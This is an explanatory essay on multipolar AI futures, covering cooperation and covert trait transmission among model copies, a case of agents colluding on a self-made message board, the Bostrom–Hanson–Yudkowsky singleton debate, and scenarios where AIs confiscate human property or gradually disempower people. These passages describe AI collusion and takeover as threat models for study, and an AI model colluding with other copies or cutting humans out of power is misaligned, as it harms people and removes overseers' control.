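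Cooperation is less reliable when agents must give something up. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes gave resources to groups of 12 copies of a model and let them make gifts, which doubled in value for the recipient. In each of ten generations, the more successful half of the group survived, and new copies learned from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model. These models are long out of date, so the ranking matters less than the evidence that identical copies do not automatically act as one agent, and that small differences in their history can lead them to behave differently.

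Copies may also influence one another in ways that people can't easily see. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins. A shared origin could therefore help copies stay alike, but it could also let one copy's faults spread to the others.

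The 1,200 OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in 2026 are better evidence of collusion, because nobody had arranged for them to meet. But they had similar tasks and could all gain from the same information. None of these cases shows what copies would do if they worked for years on opposite sides of a serious conflict.

Separate ownership also works against a merger into one power. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each control their own models and compete for the same customers, so even if the copies of each model were perfectly united, there would still be several rival blocs. Governments could preserve this division by blocking mergers between the companies. But one company might buy or outlast the others, or a model might acquire an aim in training that all its copies shared, whoever they worked for. Those copies could then act together across many firms and countries, and the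 number of owners would be a poor measure of the number of separate powers.

A large population of identical minds is also vulnerable because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others, much as a disease can sweep through a field of genetically identical bananas. A rival that finds such a trick does not need to match a superorganism in size. Even a very successful group therefore has a reason to keep some variety, but variety makes the group harder to hold together.

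### Whether anyone could test the claim

Bostrom can accept nearly everything Hanson says about how AI will arrive and still expect a singleton, because the claim has no deadline. If one power does not emerge after the first transition, it might emerge after the second, or by treaty. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* wanted the diagram to show multipolar worlds turning into unipolar ones within "decades or centuries", a period long enough that much else could happen first.

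Much of the claim's plausibility comes from an assumption that singletons last. Suppose that a multipolar world has a 5% chance of unifying in any decade. If unification is permanent, the chance that it has happened is about 40% after a century and more than 99% after a thousand years. If a singleton also has a 5% chance of breaking up in any decade, the world will spend only half its time under one in the long run. In general, the long-run share is

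*a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the chance of unifying and *b* is the chance of breaking up in each period. Bostrom and Shulman have given reasons to think that loyal digital police could make *b* very small. Without them, the historical record is mixed. Small bands did give way to large states, but the United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. *Pause at least after unipolarity* notes that American military dominance has also weakened a great deal since 2000, though its author expects the next kind to be more stable.

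Some of the premises are easier to test than the conclusion. If distrust between workers is what limits firm size, then firms that replace most of their staff with copies of one model should be able to grow much larger than their competitors. Hanson would expect them to grow only a little. Researchers could also give copies different jobs for months and measure how far their aims diverge and how much useful knowledge they lose at each reset.

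*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives about a 50% chance that the world will settle into a lasting outcome by the end of 2031, which could be one power, several powers or a catastrophe. It considers people more likely to attempt an outcome with one power than one with several. On Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), 59 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 33%. The question is due to resolve in 2050, which may be too early to capture the kind of slow merger Bostrom had in mind.

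## How humans fare when many AIs share power

People could fare badly even if no single power ever controlled the world. In December 2008, Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't pull far ahead of one another than that AIs as a group won't pull far ahead of humans. Leaks, common standards and trade might keep every AI within a few months of its rivals, but that would do little to help people who couldn't use what leaked.

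### A country in which nobody can invest

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky compares humans in an economy of AIs to a country that no one can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. An AI might install a better algorithm that another AI had discovered, but a person could not, because nobody designed the brain for upgrades and its neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second. Even an emulated human brain (an "em") would be hard to improve, since its software would be an undocumented copy of a biological one.

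The comparison holds for human labour but leaves out property. People in a stagnant country can still buy shares abroad, and people who couldn't improve their own minds could still own computers, companies and land.

Workers might also take comfort from David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or design 100 machine parts in an hour, while a person can write 50 reports or design one part in that time. The AI gives up a tenth of a part for each report it writes, and the person gives up only a fiftieth. Both gain if the person writes reports and the AI buys them for a twentieth of a part each.

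Even if the law holds, the person may earn too little to live on. If the AI costs $2 an hour to rent, it produces a report for a fifth of a cent, so nobody will pay a person more than that for one. The person, who writes 50 reports an hour, then earns at most ten cents an hour. If the AI has to spend more than three minutes checking each hour of the person's work, the person isn't worth hiring even for no pay.

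Yudkowsky observed that Ricardo's law seems to imply that unemployment should not exist. He attributed unemployment to taxes, minimum wages and, above all, the trouble of training and supervising people whom employers don't trust. Explaining anything to a person would also seem extremely slow to a mind that ran thousands of times faster.

He also wrote an imaginary dialogue about the rise of humans, in which a sceptic predicts that hominids will trade ideas with chimpanzees because of comparative advantage. The other speaker answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth. People start from a stronger position than chimpanzees did, because they can talk to AIs and legally own everything that AIs use.

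### Whether AIs would respect human property

Hanson expected the law to protect people even if their work was worth nothing. He argued that strangers cooperate on a large scale because they dislike risk, mostly disagree about resources that fighting would destroy, and have institutions that enforce bargains. AIs would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing or killing humans would endanger the rules that protected their own property. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, as he thought pit bull owners should for their dogs.

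Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to write humans out of the legal system, since humans would be slow, defenceless and unproductive. AIs that could inspect the source code of their advisers would also have fewer problems with trust than people do. He doubted that self-interest alone holds even human society together. People keep agreements partly from a sense of honour, and he thought truly selfish people would have to spend far more on policing.

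Hanson replied that economists usually model agents as selfish and still find that they can cooperate, at somewhat greater expense. He thought AIs would find it hard to coordinate to exterminate humans while keeping their own institutions intact.

His argument is strongest if the victims can't be clearly distinguished from everyone else. An AI that helped to confiscate human property because humans were slow might expect to be next when faster AIs arrived. But governments have often robbed a clearly marked group without endangering everybody else's property. Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1541, and the people who bought it from him generally kept it. The United States took most of its territory from Native Americans while its courts enforced contracts among settlers. Uganda suffered badly after it expelled its Asian minority in 1972, but largely because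 that minority had run much of its trade. Excluding people would do little harm to an AI economy that barely depended on them.

Carl Shulman argued that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved murdering a disproportionately prosperous minority and taking its property, often where the wealth gap was much smaller than it would be between humans and ems. "Most" is probably too strong, since the description fits the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire but not the Roma or most victims of the Khmer Rouge. AIs might also lack the envy and ethnic hatred behind such killings.

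Shulman also argues that humans could be in danger even if nobody hates them. Rulers usually have a selfish reason to spare people they despise, because they can tax or trade with them. That reason disappears once those people's work is worth less than their keep and the resources that keep them alive would be more valuable elsewhere. Even a well-meaning majority could endanger humans by dividing all wealth equally among trillions of ems and a few billion people, since each share might be enough to run an em but too little to feed a person.

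Hanson asked whether his critics could not imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich. Poor majorities have tolerated rich minorities for most of recorded history. But those minorities usually commanded the soldiers, whereas human owners might depend on AI soldiers.

In "Two Visions of Heritage" (9 December 2008), Hanson wrote that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most of their income to a few old owners, or "ancients", any more than people today would let a few companies own every word and charge for its use. He thought they would probably enforce more limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then get a tiny fraction of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace the legal system,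 and what they would be thinking as they did it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies.

Yudkowsky's question is a serious problem for the defence. If AIs could cancel most human claims once those became too expensive, they could presumably cancel the rest, so people would have to rely on their remaining claims being too small to fight over. Measured in energy, those claims could be small, since the food eaten by eight billion people supplies about 0.8 terawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But crops alone take up about a tenth of the world's land, and an AI economy might have other uses for it.

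### Horses and workers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares workers to horses to describe how people could lose their livelihoods without anybody breaking the law. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and the horse population grew, but then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to around 10 million, largely because people enjoy riding.

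Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 17* assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are strong. Under these assumptions, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, as they do in Hanson's em economy, and perhaps below what a person needs to live. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, which now includes the machines that do the work. Unlike horses, which owned nothing, people could live on this income. It would be so large that people with investments could become very rich, and a small part of it could support everyone else.

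In a talk that the post quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen says that smart machines will always complement human work, although whose work they complement will change. He had just listened to a doctor whose job sounded to him more like being a friend, persuader and motivational coach. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely wealthy and to employ many others as what he calls personal servants.

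Grace agrees that machines have raised the value of human work over the long term. But once a machine can do everything a person can, she finds it hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run. Cowen's servants could earn more than that only if their employers specifically wanted a human. Some would, just as audiences still watch people play chess even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But most of these employers would probably be rich humans, so Cowen's optimism also depends on some people keeping their wealth.

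One proposal in the post would spread that wealth more widely. The government would buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and temporarily stop them from selling it. As machines reduced the value of a person's labour, the dividends would rise to make up for it.

### When minds can copy themselves

Redistribution becomes much harder if digital minds can claim it too. A fund of $100 trillion a year could pay $1,000 to each of 100 billion minds, but a million ems that doubled their number every month would exceed that limit within 17 months. Bostrom thought any common fund would eventually have this problem, because the groups that reproduce most come to make up most of the population. Software could bring it on sooner because it could reproduce far faster than people. Societies could avoid the problem by making parents provide for their offspring from their own resources.

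Moving into space would only delay the shortage. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. After 300 years of expansion at a constant speed, the volume would be growing by 1% a year.

Copying would also cause trouble for democracy. Another commenter noted that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. A society could hardly keep all three if a rich mind could pay for a million copies of itself. Denying digital minds the vote could protect human voters, but it would be a serious injustice if those minds were conscious.

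Bostrom worried that competition could remove whatever made the lives of digital minds worth living. Ems (emulated human minds) might replace parts of themselves with standard modules that did the same job more cheaply, until the most productive workers had no experiences. He called the result a "Disneyland without children", a highly advanced society with nobody in it to benefit. This could happen only if very capable thinking doesn't require consciousness, and nobody knows whether it does.

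He also thought much of human art and play might serve to show off qualities that AIs could prove more easily through an audit. A commenter asked why men don't already try to attract women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth and fitness. Another answered that the first man to try it would look weird, so people may keep inefficient ways of showing off even when an easier one is available. Minds under much stronger competitive pressure might have to give them up.

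### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose control of the world without any AI seizing power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AIs take over these roles, people can no longer pressure institutions by withholding their work. Losing influence over one institution can also weaken people's influence over others. Companies that prosper without workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that lives on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to voters.

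Hanson's point about coordination does not apply to this argument, because nobody has to plan the exclusion of humans. Legislatures could change the law gradually and by the proper procedures, while the law still kept the peace among AIs.

Oil states provide some evidence. Several Gulf monarchies have lived mainly on oil revenue and have never given their citizens much say in government. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive if they are in place beforehand, although Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers and civil servants.

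One reply is that people with loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and could vote for safeguards while they still controlled their governments. This is a good answer to the worry that people would gradually lose control without noticing. It is less convincing when the pressure comes from competition, because a country might knowingly replace its human officials to avoid falling behind its rivals.

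Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which a very small group of humans stays in charge. Economic and political elites have always needed other people's labour, and Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions. With capable AI and robots, elites would have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income and might undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

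Carvalho also criticizes the argument from comparative advantage for usually treating human skills as fixed. People competing with AI may stop learning new skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Their productivity could then fall so far that machines would use less energy than people even in the jobs that suit people best.

The claim about incentives is slightly overstated, since people support strangers and animals even when they gain nothing from it. But most people's income would then depend on the generosity of a few. Carvalho recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions, which would have to be made while elites still needed everyone else.

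### Whether owning capital would be enough

People who owned part of the AI economy would be safer, but they might not keep their share of it. Britain's landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with much of the country's wealth and control of Parliament. Farming then fell from about a third of national income in 1801 to about a fifteenth in 1901, and many of the new fortunes went to people who built factories and railways. Landowners with coal or city land did very well, but the landed class as a whole lost its dominance, mostly without violence.

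A simple calculation shows how people could get richer and still lose control. Suppose humans own everything at first and reinvest what they earn, but each time the economy doubles, a fraction *q* of their share passes to AIs that found companies or keep some of what they earn. After *n* doublings, the human share is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

and human wealth is 2^*n* times that fraction of its starting value.

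| Share lost per doubling | Human share after 10 doublings | Human wealth after 10 doublings | Human share after 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times as large | 61% |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times as large | 0.5% |
| 30% | 3% | 29 times as large | 0.000002% |

If the economy doubled every month, 50 doublings would take just over four years. If people's share of the economy shrank by 10% with each doubling, they would end up enormously rich by today's standards but own almost none of the economy. They might still struggle to buy land, because its price depends on what other bidders can pay.

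A law against AIs owning property would reduce the loss, at least in theory. But shareholders already struggle to supervise human managers who know the business better than they do, and they would find it much harder to supervise AIs that made decisions faster than any person could follow.

### Hanson's view of our descendants

Hanson would not be very surprised if people lost control in the long run. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1% but expects artificial life with values unlike ours to rule the Earth eventually. The takeover story requires sudden local growth, which Hanson has always doubted. It also requires the AI's priorities to change radically as it grows, which he thinks makes the story even less likely.

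In the same interview, he says that a powerful AI could pursue a goal recklessly only if it had no equals. Among a million similar AIs, each would have to get what it wanted without angering the rest. This is a good reason to expect AIs to restrain one another, but they would have to restrain themselves towards people only if people, or their allies, could still cause trouble. He also describes corporations as superintelligent agents that already seem reasonably well aligned with society, but corporations depend on human workers and customers, a dependence that Kulveit and co-authors expect to disappear.

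Hanson already accepted that values would change in the 2008 debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He noted that farming and industrial life at first seemed immoral to people used to older ways, and he expected values to keep changing. As an example, he said ems would be calmer about being deleted, and that this didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody valued what we value. If the answer was "nothing", he thought we should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

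That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to try to change the outcome. A medieval peasant might have hated much about modern life, and few people now would want to go back, but we judge the change by the values it gave us. Our descendants would probably approve of their own values too, whatever they were.

Past changes of this kind also took many generations, so nobody lived through all of them. Hanson's objection to a sudden takeover by one project doesn't rule out an equally large change across the whole economy within one lifetime. The fastest ems would experience thousands of years during the short em era he describes. A person who was 40 when it began might be only 42 when minds as far removed from us as we are from the pyramid builders were running the world.
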